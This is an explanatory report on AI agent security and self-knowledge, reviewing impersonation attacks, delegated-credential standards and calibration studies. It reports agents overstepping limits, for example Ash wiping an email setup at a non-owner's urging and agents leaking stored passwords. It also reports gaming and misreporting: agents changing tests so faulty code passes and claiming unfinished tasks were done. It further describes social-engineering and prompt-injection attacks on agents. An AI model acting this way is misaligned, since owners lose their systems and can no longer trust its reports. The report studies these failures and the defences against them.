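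Ash sent the message to its full mailing list and beyond. According to the label on the session log, it contacted at least 52 agents. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook and failed only because its account there was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, study participants were asking Natalie about the message.

The eighth case mainly harmed Chris, who could at least try to restore the files. This attack would have harmed the person accused, and an email can't be taken back once others have read it. Checking the sender wouldn't have protected the recipients, because the message really did come from Ash. A reliable check of Natalie's identity would have stopped this attack, but the real Chris could have given the same order. An identity check doesn't settle whether an owner is authorised to use an agent to send accusations to all the agent's contacts.

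### Asking a suspect account to vouch for itself

In the fifteenth case study, another tester, Gabriele, emailed Doug and Mira from his personal address, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had stolen his credentials and now controlled his email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy" until he had recovered the accounts.

Both agents refused at once. Mira pointed out that the message was urgent, appealed to authority and asked it to distrust established contacts, all typical of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access). These were good reasons for doubt, and the agents' conclusion was correct.

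The two agents then checked the claim by asking Andy about it on Discord. He assured them that he was still their creator, and both accepted his word as proof. But the email had said that a thief controlled Andy's Discord account, and a thief would have given much the same answer. Shapira and colleagues call this circular verification, because the agents relied on the suspect account to establish that it was trustworthy.

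Probability theory shows why the reply was worth so little. Let G be the hypothesis that the genuine Andy controls the account, T the hypothesis that a thief does, and R the reply. Then

P(G | R) / P(T | R) = [P(G) / P(T)] × [P(R | G) / P(R | T)].

The first fraction on the right gives the odds before the agents asked, and the second measures how much the reply should change them. A thief would be about as likely as Andy to send the reply, so the second fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. After the reply, the agents still had good reason to think the email was false.

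Doug and Mira also each took the other's agreement as confirmation. One of them noted on Discord that the other had caught the attempt too, and called this "good redundancy". Redundancy is useful because one check can still work when the other fails, but both agents relied on Andy's Discord account, so a thief who controlled it could have deceived both at once. Their agreement would have been stronger evidence if one of them had checked another way, such as by phoning a colleague of Andy's.

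### The owner who is locked out

If the email had been true, the agents would have gone on obeying a thief and ignoring their owner. Having lost his accounts, Andy would have had to write from an unfamiliar address, with some urgency, and ask the agents to distrust their usual contact. These same features made Gabriele's email suspicious.

Gabriele offered to prove his identity with photographs or by answering questions about things Andy would know. Both agents refused. Doug answered, "You're offering authentication methods you control", and said that accepting them would let the sender decide what counted as proof. Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound but point out that it leaves a real owner with no way to regain the agent's trust. Mira had listed an actual compromise of the account as a possible explanation but did not consider what would follow if it were correct.

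SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes experiments by Okta on OpenClaw agents running several models. In one, the researchers simulated an attacker taking over the owner's Telegram account, which controlled the agent. The agent refused to give them an access token in the chat, but they got it to take and post a screenshot that showed the token. This was a single demonstration, and Okta has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells identity management.

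An agent that is harder to persuade is safer from impostors but also harder for a locked-out owner to regain control of. The owner can avoid this trade-off by arranging a recovery method in advance, such as a code kept offline or a second administrator whose account the software already recognises. An attacker can't choose the method because it is already fixed. An owner who still controls the machine running the agent can stop it or restore its files directly, without persuading it. Someone who rents an agent as a service may have only a chat account, and so depends much more on a prearranged recovery method.

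### What a sound check requires

A reliable identity check starts with an identifier that the sender cannot choose. People can copy a display name or forge the sender's address on an email. Discord assigns each user ID, so an impostor can't copy one by editing a profile. But a user ID identifies an account, which someone other than its owner may be using. Doug and Mira already based their trust on Andy's user ID, so the remedy proposed for the eighth case would not have protected them if a thief had taken over his account. Multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, makes such a takeover harder.

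Ordinary code, rather than the model, should check the sender's identity. Ash showed in the first channel that a model can use a user ID to expose an impostor, but nothing forced it to do so in the second. Code can compare the ID on every incoming message with a stored one, regardless of the channel or how convincing the message sounds. The code that runs tool calls can then use the result. For example, it can refuse to run a shutdown command unless the verified owner sent it, even if the model believes an impostor.

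Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, give similar advice for stored data. They recommend limiting each database query to what the user may see and filtering the results before they enter the context window. An agent should not be able to open a record that its user cannot open in the normal application.

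Keeping credentials away from the model matters for the same reason. In one of the Okta tests, researchers asked an agent only to complete a form for a fictitious business, and it entered all its stored passwords and keys in a visible field. Another agent handed over a token that can be used to get new access, and warned only afterwards that it should be revoked. The model may repeat a secret in its context window to anyone, just as it may repeat any other text there.

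An agent must also keep the results of a check when the session or channel changes. Ash's suspicion was recorded only in the history of one channel, so the attacker avoided it by opening another. In the sixteenth case study, Doug warned Mira about Natalie's requests to move files, and Mira then announced that it would stop complying with them. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may have lasted only as long as the conversation.

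Writing such warnings into the agent's own memory helps only until someone persuades the agent to delete them. Ash's attacker targeted files that included Ash's records of people. A safer design keeps the list of suspect accounts, indexed by user ID, where the software reads it on every message and the agent cannot edit it.

### Credentials that name both the person and the agent

The services an agent uses, such as a calendar or a bank, also need to know whether a person or an agent sent a request, and on whose behalf. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines authenticated delegation as instructing an AI system in a way that lets third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions its actions require. The paper adds that this can be similar to how people already authorise a calendar application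 to read their appointments.

Such permissions usually rely on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets one program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, also uses OAuth for authorisation over the web. OAuth centres on a token, a piece of data that the program presents with each request.

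Suppose that an employee, Maria, wants an agent to arrange her meetings. She signs in to her company's login server, which shows her what the agent wants to do. When she approves, the server issues a token with entries like these:

| Entry | Example | What the calendar service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's login server | The service trusts this server, and its signature is valid |
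| Person | Maria | Maria may use this calendar |
| Agent | Scheduling agent 12 | The company has registered this agent and not suspended it |
| Intended service | The calendar | The token is for this service and no other |
| Permitted actions | Read events, add events | The requested action is on the list |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | That time has not passed |

The login server signs these entries with a private key that only it holds. The calendar service uses the matching public key to confirm that the server wrote them and that nobody has changed them since. If the agent, or someone who has deceived it, alters the expiry time or adds a permission, the signature no longer matches and the service rejects the request. No language model takes part in this decision, so a persuasive message can't affect it.

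The agent should then be able to take only the actions that all three sets of permissions allow:

allowed actions = (what Maria may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the token permits).

Maria can delete events and read her mail, but the agent cannot do either with this token. If Maria loses access to the calendar, the agent should lose it too, as long as the service checks her current rights rather than relying only on the token.

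In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes agents that do a job for a business from agents that do a task for an individual. An agent that sorts support tickets belongs to no single employee, so it should have its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes a company's servers usually works for a particular engineer, so each of its requests should carry both the agent's identity and the engineer's. Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it.

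Credentials of this kind could have limited what an impostor achieved if the scaffold had required the requester to log in before it used the owner's permissions, though they would not have enabled Ash to identify who was writing to it. The false Chris had a display name but no login, so the scaffold would have had no token to act for the real Chris. This protection works only where software between the agent and the resource checks the token. Ash had unrestricted access to the command line and could edit its own files directly, so a token would have made no difference there.

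### Shared passwords and stolen tokens

It has quickly become common for people to give an agent their own password, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The service then cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's, and the agent can do everything the person can. Running an agent under someone's ordinary account on their own computer has much the same effect.

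Keys that never expire are another shortcut. Many services issue one to a program and accept it from anyone who presents it. Ordinary OAuth tokens are also bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. NIST notes that such keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, logs and Markdown files. OpenClaw stores an agent's memory and instructions in Markdown.

Making tokens expire quickly limits how long a stolen one is useful. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token less useful even before it expires. It ties the token to a public key, and the program that receives the token holds the matching private key. The program signs a short statement with the private key for each request, and the service checks that signature as well as the token. Someone who has copied only the token cannot produce the signature.

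The scaffold can also keep the token out of the model's reach by using a proxy, a separate program that receives the agent's request, adds the token and forwards the request to the service. Thakker recommends combining a proxy with short-lived tokens that cover only the call being made. He also warns that people undo the benefit by leaving a refresh token beside a short-lived one. A refresh token is effectively a long-lived secret, because its holder can use it to obtain new access tokens.

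A secure token can still grant permissions that are too broad. Traditional OAuth scopes are coarse labels, such as "read mail", that do not specify which mail or for what purpose. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe permissions in much finer detail. Other specifications cover how to reduce permissions as one agent passes work to another.

MCP has a feature called elicitation that lets a running task request more information from the user. This is useful when an instruction is unclear, but if the user supplies a password in response, the agent could use it to impersonate them. The MCP specification includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information. The warning protects users only if developers follow it, and users may not know it exists.

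### Where NIST's work stands

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is working on identity and authorisation. Also in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April, including on ways to prevent and limit prompt injection, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses.

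On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines are not specific to agents. The same month, the NCCoE outlined a plan to demonstrate how agents can be identified and authorised in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

NIST then published ten design tenets for agent identity systems on 27 October, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have an identity separate from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved in higher-stakes actions. The system should keep what the agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in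 a log the agent cannot alter. Such a log would have preserved evidence of the attack on Ash even after the attacker had told Ash to delete its files.

The tenets are principles, and NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of them. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main login standards, wrote in a March reply to NIST that the identity layer agents depend on is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

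By mid-November 2026, the NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. According to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE will release material and review feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The final product will be a practice guide with example systems and build details, but the demonstrations it will describe are still to come.

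Progress is likely to be slower for consumers than for companies. A company can register its own agents and decide how they log in. An online shop has little or no control over the agents its customers use, and if a customer has given an agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell that an agent is using the account. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early-stage.

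### What a valid credential does not prove

Suppose the agent in the overnight mail example has a perfect delegated credential. When the attacker's email leads it to search the mailbox for bank statements, the mail service finds a valid signature, the right person, a registered agent, a permitted action and an expiry time that has not passed. The service finds the same when the agent sends the statements to the attacker. Every check is correct, because the agent is who it claims to be and has permission to read and send mail. But the credential does not record whose text led the agent to make the request.

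The records can then mislead investigators too. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes guidance that six national cybersecurity agencies, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, published in May 2026. It describes a confused deputy, an agent with too many privileges that acts under a trusted identity, so that the system's logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". The logs correctly record the agent and the person it works for, so an investigator who reads only the logs would have no reason to suspect a third party.

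Hiding the token from the model doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need to steal the token. Thakker told Help Net Security that a proxy which adds credentials to any request the agent makes is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". The proxy must limit which agent may send which requests to which destinations. Biometric Update reports that the NIST tenets call for combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and fixed access rules, because no single measure solves the confused deputy problem.

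If the owner had to approve each new access, they might notice when a request makes no sense. But NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit in ordinary logins by sending one authentication prompt after another until the victim accepts.

A credential can protect better when it covers one exact transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate. The mandate is tied to the transaction by a hash, a short value computed from the transaction's contents that changes if they change. If an injected instruction later makes the agent substitute another payee, the hash no longer matches. Lan and colleagues later added a rule that each mandate can be used only once, so an attacker cannot replay an old one.

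This works for payments because a person can state the payee and the amount beforehand. An owner who asks an agent to answer the overnight mail doesn't yet know what the messages say or what the replies should contain. The credential for that task has to let the agent read messages from strangers and reply to them, which is all the access the attacker in the example needs.

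## How well agents recognise the limits of their competence

A valid credential authorises an agent to take an action, but does not ensure that the agent can carry it out properly. Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which an agent caused damage because it attempted something it could not do, or did not notice what else it was changing. Such failures can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also provoke them.

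An agent that recognises its limits can predict whether it will succeed, notice that it lacks information and ask for it, foresee side effects, and check the result before reporting it. These abilities are separate. For example, an agent may ask sensible questions throughout a job, fail at it, and still report it as finished.

### The email that stayed on the server

The first case study in *Agents of Chaos* involves all four abilities. Natalie, who was not Ash's owner, asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password in an email. Ash agreed, within limits. It then revealed on a public Discord channel that the secret existed, while stating that it would "reply silently via email only".

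Natalie asked Ash to delete the email, but its mail program had no command for that. When she kept pressing, Ash raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account on its machine, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash then wiped its mail set-up and said the reset was complete.

Ash's owner, Chris, checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found Natalie's message still there. The reset had affected only the software on Ash's machine, so Ash had lost access to the mail without deleting any of it. Chris had to reinstall the software by hand. The next day, Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" in a post about the episode on Moltbook.

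Ash asked before acting, but it asked Natalie, who wanted the email gone, rather than Chris, who owned the account. It failed to predict that a local reset would leave the server's copy in place, and did not consider that Chris would lose the use of the account. It then reported success without checking the mailbox, which the reset had made harder to access. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could simply have asked Natalie to change her password.

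The false report could have done more harm than the reset. If the password had been real, Natalie would have had no reason to change it, believing that the email no longer existed. Unlike a chatbot's factual error, an agent's false report of its own actions creates a false record of the state of a system, and people and other programs may base later decisions on it.

### Jobs without an end

The fourth case study began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, so their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The team then tried to produce a real loop, with a non-owner giving the instructions.

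The tester first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped. The tester then asked it to record the time of each check in one of the files it was monitoring, so that each check would change the file. Ash started one background program to update the file and another to monitor it, gave neither a condition for stopping, and declared "Setup Complete!"

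The tester then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later, but it left the existing two running and offered to build a larger version. Ash could evidently foresee the side effects when asked, but it had not considered them when it set up the job.

In a third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not intervene. Flux recognised the mistake after about six minutes.

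Finally, the tester told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The paper and the website report different lengths for this exchange. It used only about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day if it lasted the nine days given in the paper. But the agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux scheduled a job that would check indefinitely for Ash's messages.

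In the fifth case study, Natalie separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her. Each created a file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, until the agents' owner, Andy, confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. The agents had not warned him that his storage was filling up.

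Ten such attachments come to about 100 megabytes, far less than the 20 gigabytes on each agent's machine, so the mail server presumably reached a lower limit of its own. Large attachments can also overload a mailbox that no agent manages. The growing memory files are therefore better evidence of a weakness in the agents than the server's failure is.

An outsider can exploit each of these lapses with an ordinary request. They can disable an agent by asking for a task that it can attempt only by destructive means. They can waste the owner's money by asking the agent to remember everything, or to monitor something without saying when to stop. If an agent reports success without checking, an outsider can get it to assure its owner that a problem no longer exists. Attackers can also cause loops by prompt injection, which succeeded more than 80% of the time in earlier work cited by Shapira and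 colleagues.

### Levels of autonomy and the missing self-model

Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a self-model, which would let an agent recognise when a task exceeds its competence or when it should defer to its owner. They describe the problem using a scale that adapts the levels of autonomy for self-driving vehicles to other artificial agents. The scale comes from *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) by Mirsky, who also co-wrote *Agents of Chaos*.

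| Level | Division of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | The machine follows fixed steps | A factory arm that continues even when a part is missing |
| L1: support | The agent helps with actions that a person performs | A grammar checker whose suggestions need the user's approval |
| L2: occasional autonomy | The agent carries out well-defined subtasks alone | A robotic vacuum that needs help with new obstacles |
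| L3: limited autonomy | The agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| L4: full autonomy under constraints | The agent works alone continuously, and a person can override it | A warehouse robot in a fenced facility |
| L5: full autonomy | The agent works alone in all conditions | A digital agronomist that manages planting, irrigation and harvesting |

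According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw agents take L4 actions, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, with L2 understanding. An L2 agent may get stuck and wait for help, whereas an L3 agent monitors its own limits and hands over control when it reaches them. Ash, which wiped an account without consulting its owner, fits the description of an agent with too much power for its understanding.

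The agents in the study did hand decisions back to people, but not reliably when they were about to cause damage. They often asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when they had orders to work independently. They also referred unusual or suspicious emails to their owners. After disagreeing with Doug about Natalie's file requests, Mira asked Andy whether her approach or Doug's was right.

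The scale also describes who makes decisions, so "L2 understanding" applies it to something it was not designed to measure. The L4 part of the claim reflects the permissions that the team gave the agents, which an owner can reduce without changing an agent's competence.

To refute the claim, researchers could give agents a mixture of tasks that they can and cannot complete, without saying which are which. If the agents mostly handed back the tasks they would have failed, they would have the self-knowledge that L3 requires. Counting their questions would not be enough, because an agent could ask constantly and still miss the tasks it cannot complete.

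To foresee side effects, an agent has to look beyond the immediate request. Mirsky describes a five-step model, developed with Peter Stone, for deciding when to depart from an instruction. The agent keeps its standing goals in view, interprets the request, infers the plan behind it, checks whether that plan conflicts with those goals and, if it does, proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or refuses. A guide robot, for example, might be able to make the next turn safely but recognise that the route leads to a crossing its user can't manage. In Ash's case, the standing goal would have been to keep Chris's mail working, and the agent could have proposed a new password instead.

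### Measuring whether an agent knows its chances

Predicting success is the easiest of the four abilities to measure, because researchers can ask the agent for a probability and compare it with the outcome. An agent is well calibrated if its probabilities match its results, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success.

The Brier score measures the size of its errors. If pᵢ is the stated probability of success on task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, the score over n tasks is

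B = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0. Suppose an agent gives itself a 0.9 probability of success on each of ten tasks and completes five. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41. An agent that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25, however many tasks it completes.

An agent that states the same probability p every time and succeeds on a share q of the tasks gets an average Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is the penalty for misjudging the success rate, and it is zero when p equals q. An agent therefore gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success, so researchers can also use the Brier score as a training reward.

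An agent that always estimated 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on the ten tasks in the example, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. That requires discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

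A model can discriminate fairly well between problems it can and can't solve and still be badly overconfident. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's estimates of its chance of success averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had always said 0.5. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, and it solved three of the eight problems it rated between 0.80 and 0.89 but only two of the 42 it rated below 0.60. A mathematician could use that ranking to decide which problems to try first, while ignoring the probabilities.

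### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Most of the evidence on how well agents predict their own success comes from programming, where automated tests can determine whether the agent succeeded. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling apart the tasks they would solve and those they would fail. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell as general ability rose, but the other two families showed no such trend.

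Agents do not reliably get better at predicting their own success during a task, even though they learn more about the problem as they work. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models a set of 500 software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and had them estimate their chance of eventual success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling eventual successes from failures at the end than at the beginning. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

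Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs, which required changes to about four files on average. One agent attempted each repair, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It gave one estimate before the attempt and another after the repair was complete. In a third condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished repair before giving its estimate. The table shows the Brier scores.

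| Model | Repairs that succeeded | Before the attempt | Ordinary review | Review that looks for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Every score is worse than the 0.25 that an agent would get by always estimating a 50% chance of success. Before the attempts, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 99% chance of success on average, but fewer than a quarter succeeded. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, agents gave at least a 70% chance to 62% of the repairs that failed, but less than a 30% chance to only 11% of those that succeeded.

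Estimates made partway through the work were no more useful. The second agent gave an average 58% chance of success after seeing a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's work, and 17% after seeing three-quarters. The estimates fell about as much for repairs that later succeeded as for those that failed, so the drop was little help in telling them apart. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found rising confidence in the Sonnet models. They asked the working agent itself and used other models and easier tasks, any of which could explain the difference. More information did not reliably help the agents predict the outcome in either study.

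These models all have newer successors, and 100 tasks are too few for precise comparisons between methods. The success rates are also uncertain when an agent attempts each task only once. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes a way to reduce this uncertainty in command-line tasks by averaging five estimates for each task and comparing them with the results of repeated attempts.

### When agents ask and when they go ahead

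An agent that doubts it will succeed can still cause damage if it doesn't ask the user first. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 simulated high-stakes tasks, half from programming and half from everyday life. In each task, the agent could find a reason to consult the user before going ahead. For example, one batch of disability assessments listed a blind claimant's status as unconfirmed because the request for evidence had gone out in a format he could not read. The agents had a tool for messaging the user and instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check when warranted.

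Without memories from earlier sessions, most of the models did well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 went ahead without asking in less than 1% of cases, while GPT-5.6 did so in 15% to 18%. The low rates are evidence against any general claim that agents cannot recognise when to defer to a person, at least when they can see a reason to defer.

The researchers then gave the agents a memory of harmless work. In an earlier session, each agent had done a minor programming chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the user had told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent had written a note for future sessions, and the software loaded that note before the high-stakes task. The table shows how often the agents then acted without asking.

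| Model | Everyday life, no memory | Everyday life, with note | Programming, no memory | Programming, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79.0% | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 57.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 39.1% | 5.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16.1% | 1.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 5.0% |

A habit from programming chores therefore carried over to tasks such as handling benefits and payments. The habit also affected checks that would not have interrupted anyone. In another 100 tasks with no user available, the agent could run a slower check that would reveal a problem, and notes from the same chores led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to skip it much more often.

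Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. The agent may write a note that covers situations where the user's original instruction doesn't apply. For instance, "no need to check with me" during a clean-up may become "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". The agent may also write a suitably narrow note but apply it too broadly when it reads it later.

Both errors occurred. A model judged 599 of the notes and rated 93% of them as broader than the instruction. But even relatively narrowly worded notes led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. A raw transcript of the original session, which did not reword anything, also raised the rates of unsafe actions for all five Claude models, though usually by less than a note did. Correcting the wording of notes would therefore solve only part of the problem.

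The study does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to expose the failure and the agents had memories from only a few short sessions, not months of work with a real user. The newest Claude model in the table, Fable 5, was much less affected than the others.

Other settings can have a similar effect. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) looked for configurations that seem ordinary but make an agent do harm nobody requested. A language model proposed 1,590 harmful actions across 473 popular skills (add-on files with instructions for using a service). A search program then varied the agent's persona, memory, task list and other files, trying up to 125 versions in a simulated environment. The program was not supposed to request the harmful action or use manipulation.

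In 39.2% of cases, the search found a configuration that produced the harmful action, and it found at least one such configuration for 75.1% of the skills. These figures show that harmful configurations are often easy to find. They don't measure how many normal configurations are dangerous, because the program was given a specific harm to look for and kept adjusting the files until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. The main tests used Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Smaller tests with four other open models gave success rates from 32.5% to 75.3%.

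When instructions were ambiguous, agents sometimes chose an extreme interpretation and deleted large numbers of files or messages without checking what the user meant. In other runs, an agent messaged the wrong person and then sent many more emails to try to repair the mistake. Agents were especially unlikely to contact the user during scheduled heartbeats. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% included a change to the heartbeat file.

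Some configurations discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation, even though a separate model had rated them harmless. In one example, the search program added a "Digital Hygiene" principle that treated deletion as a core skill and instructed the agent not to seek confirmation. It also added a regular task to clean up Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent then deleted messages in bulk. An owner might write similar instructions to avoid interruptions, but the deletion is weaker evidence of poor judgement than if the agent had ignored a neutral instruction.

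The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes a case from outside the laboratory that is harder to interpret. An agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on one of the maintainers of Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, after its code contribution to the library was rejected. No operator had come forward when The Decoder reported the case, so outsiders could not establish what instructions the agent had or whether it had asked anyone before publishing.

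### Checking the work

Nöther and colleagues found false reports like Ash's from other agents, which claimed to have completed a task despite errors from their tools. An agent could avoid this by inspecting the result, but the coding experiments suggest that an ordinary review often makes it more confident without making it more accurate.

In one repair that Kaddour and colleagues examined, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, it gave a 45% chance of success and correctly said the main risk was that it might not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying software. After seeing the finished code, the reviewing agent found the logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the repair failed. The researchers suggest that plausible code distracts the reviewer from what made the task difficult, though the differences between estimates made before and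 after the attempts were not statistically significant for any one model.

Running a test gives stronger evidence than reading the code, provided that the agent doesn't change the test. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated tests for programs that worked correctly. In later sessions, the test was correct and the program had a fault, such as giving an unknown user administrator rights. The agents could not edit the program, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem.

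In 3.2% of attempts without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. Its own notes from ten of the earlier sessions raised this to 82.3%. For GPT-5.6, the figure rose from 36% to 96%. Across the Claude models, most of the altered tests now expected the faulty result, so they would pass while the fault remained and fail if a programmer later corrected it. Fable 5 changed the test in only 5.3% of attempts, although it also refused to continue in 39%.

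### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

An agent that asked about everything would avoid many of these errors but would lose much of its usefulness. Suppose that answering a question takes the owner 5 minutes, repairing a failed attempt takes 20, and asking always prevents the failure. An agent with probability p of succeeding alone should ask when 20 × (1 − p) is greater than 5, that is, when p is below 0.75. An agent that succeeds half the time but estimates its chance at 0.9 will never ask, and its owner will spend an average of 10 minutes per task on repairs instead of 5 minutes answering a question.

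Barkan and colleagues offered models simulated work contracts. A model could decline any contract, but if it accepted, it earned a dollar for completing the task and lost a dollar for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could complete half of them. A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities of success, but those probabilities were too high.

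Experience of failure helped some models. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, with its earlier results still in the context window. By the fifth, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting almost as many as before and made almost no profit. Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious about all tasks, without getting better at distinguishing those it could do from those it couldn't. The experiment penalises excessive caution, because a model that declines a task it could have completed gives up a dollar.

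The tests by Liang and colleagues do not penalise unnecessary questions. Every task contained a reason to ask or check, so an agent that consulted the user about everything would have achieved a perfect result. The tests do show that a general instruction to ask has limits. Sonnet 4.6 received the same instruction to check with the user with and without the notes, yet it went from almost always following it to usually ignoring it.

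Telling a reviewing agent to look for bugs had a clearer benefit. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviewers gave 72% of failed repairs at least a 70% chance of success. The instruction reduced that share to 45%, but it also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 and nearly doubled the number of steps. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance to a one-line repair in a library catalogue that failed. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

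For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug search lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by almost the same amount. A simple statistical correction, fitted to past results, improved calibration much more than the new prompt did. This correction is easy to apply once an owner has enough records of success and failure, but it does not improve the ranking of tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell further for bad repairs than for good ones, which suggests that the search found real faults. With so few tasks, though, the difference could be due to chance.

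Developers can also train models to state honest probabilities or to abstain when they are uncertain. One method uses the Brier score as a reward. But according to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier work of this kind trained models to judge single answers, not to predict whether an agent would eventually succeed at a long task. A model trained this way could doubt its answer to a factual question and still start a background program that never stops.

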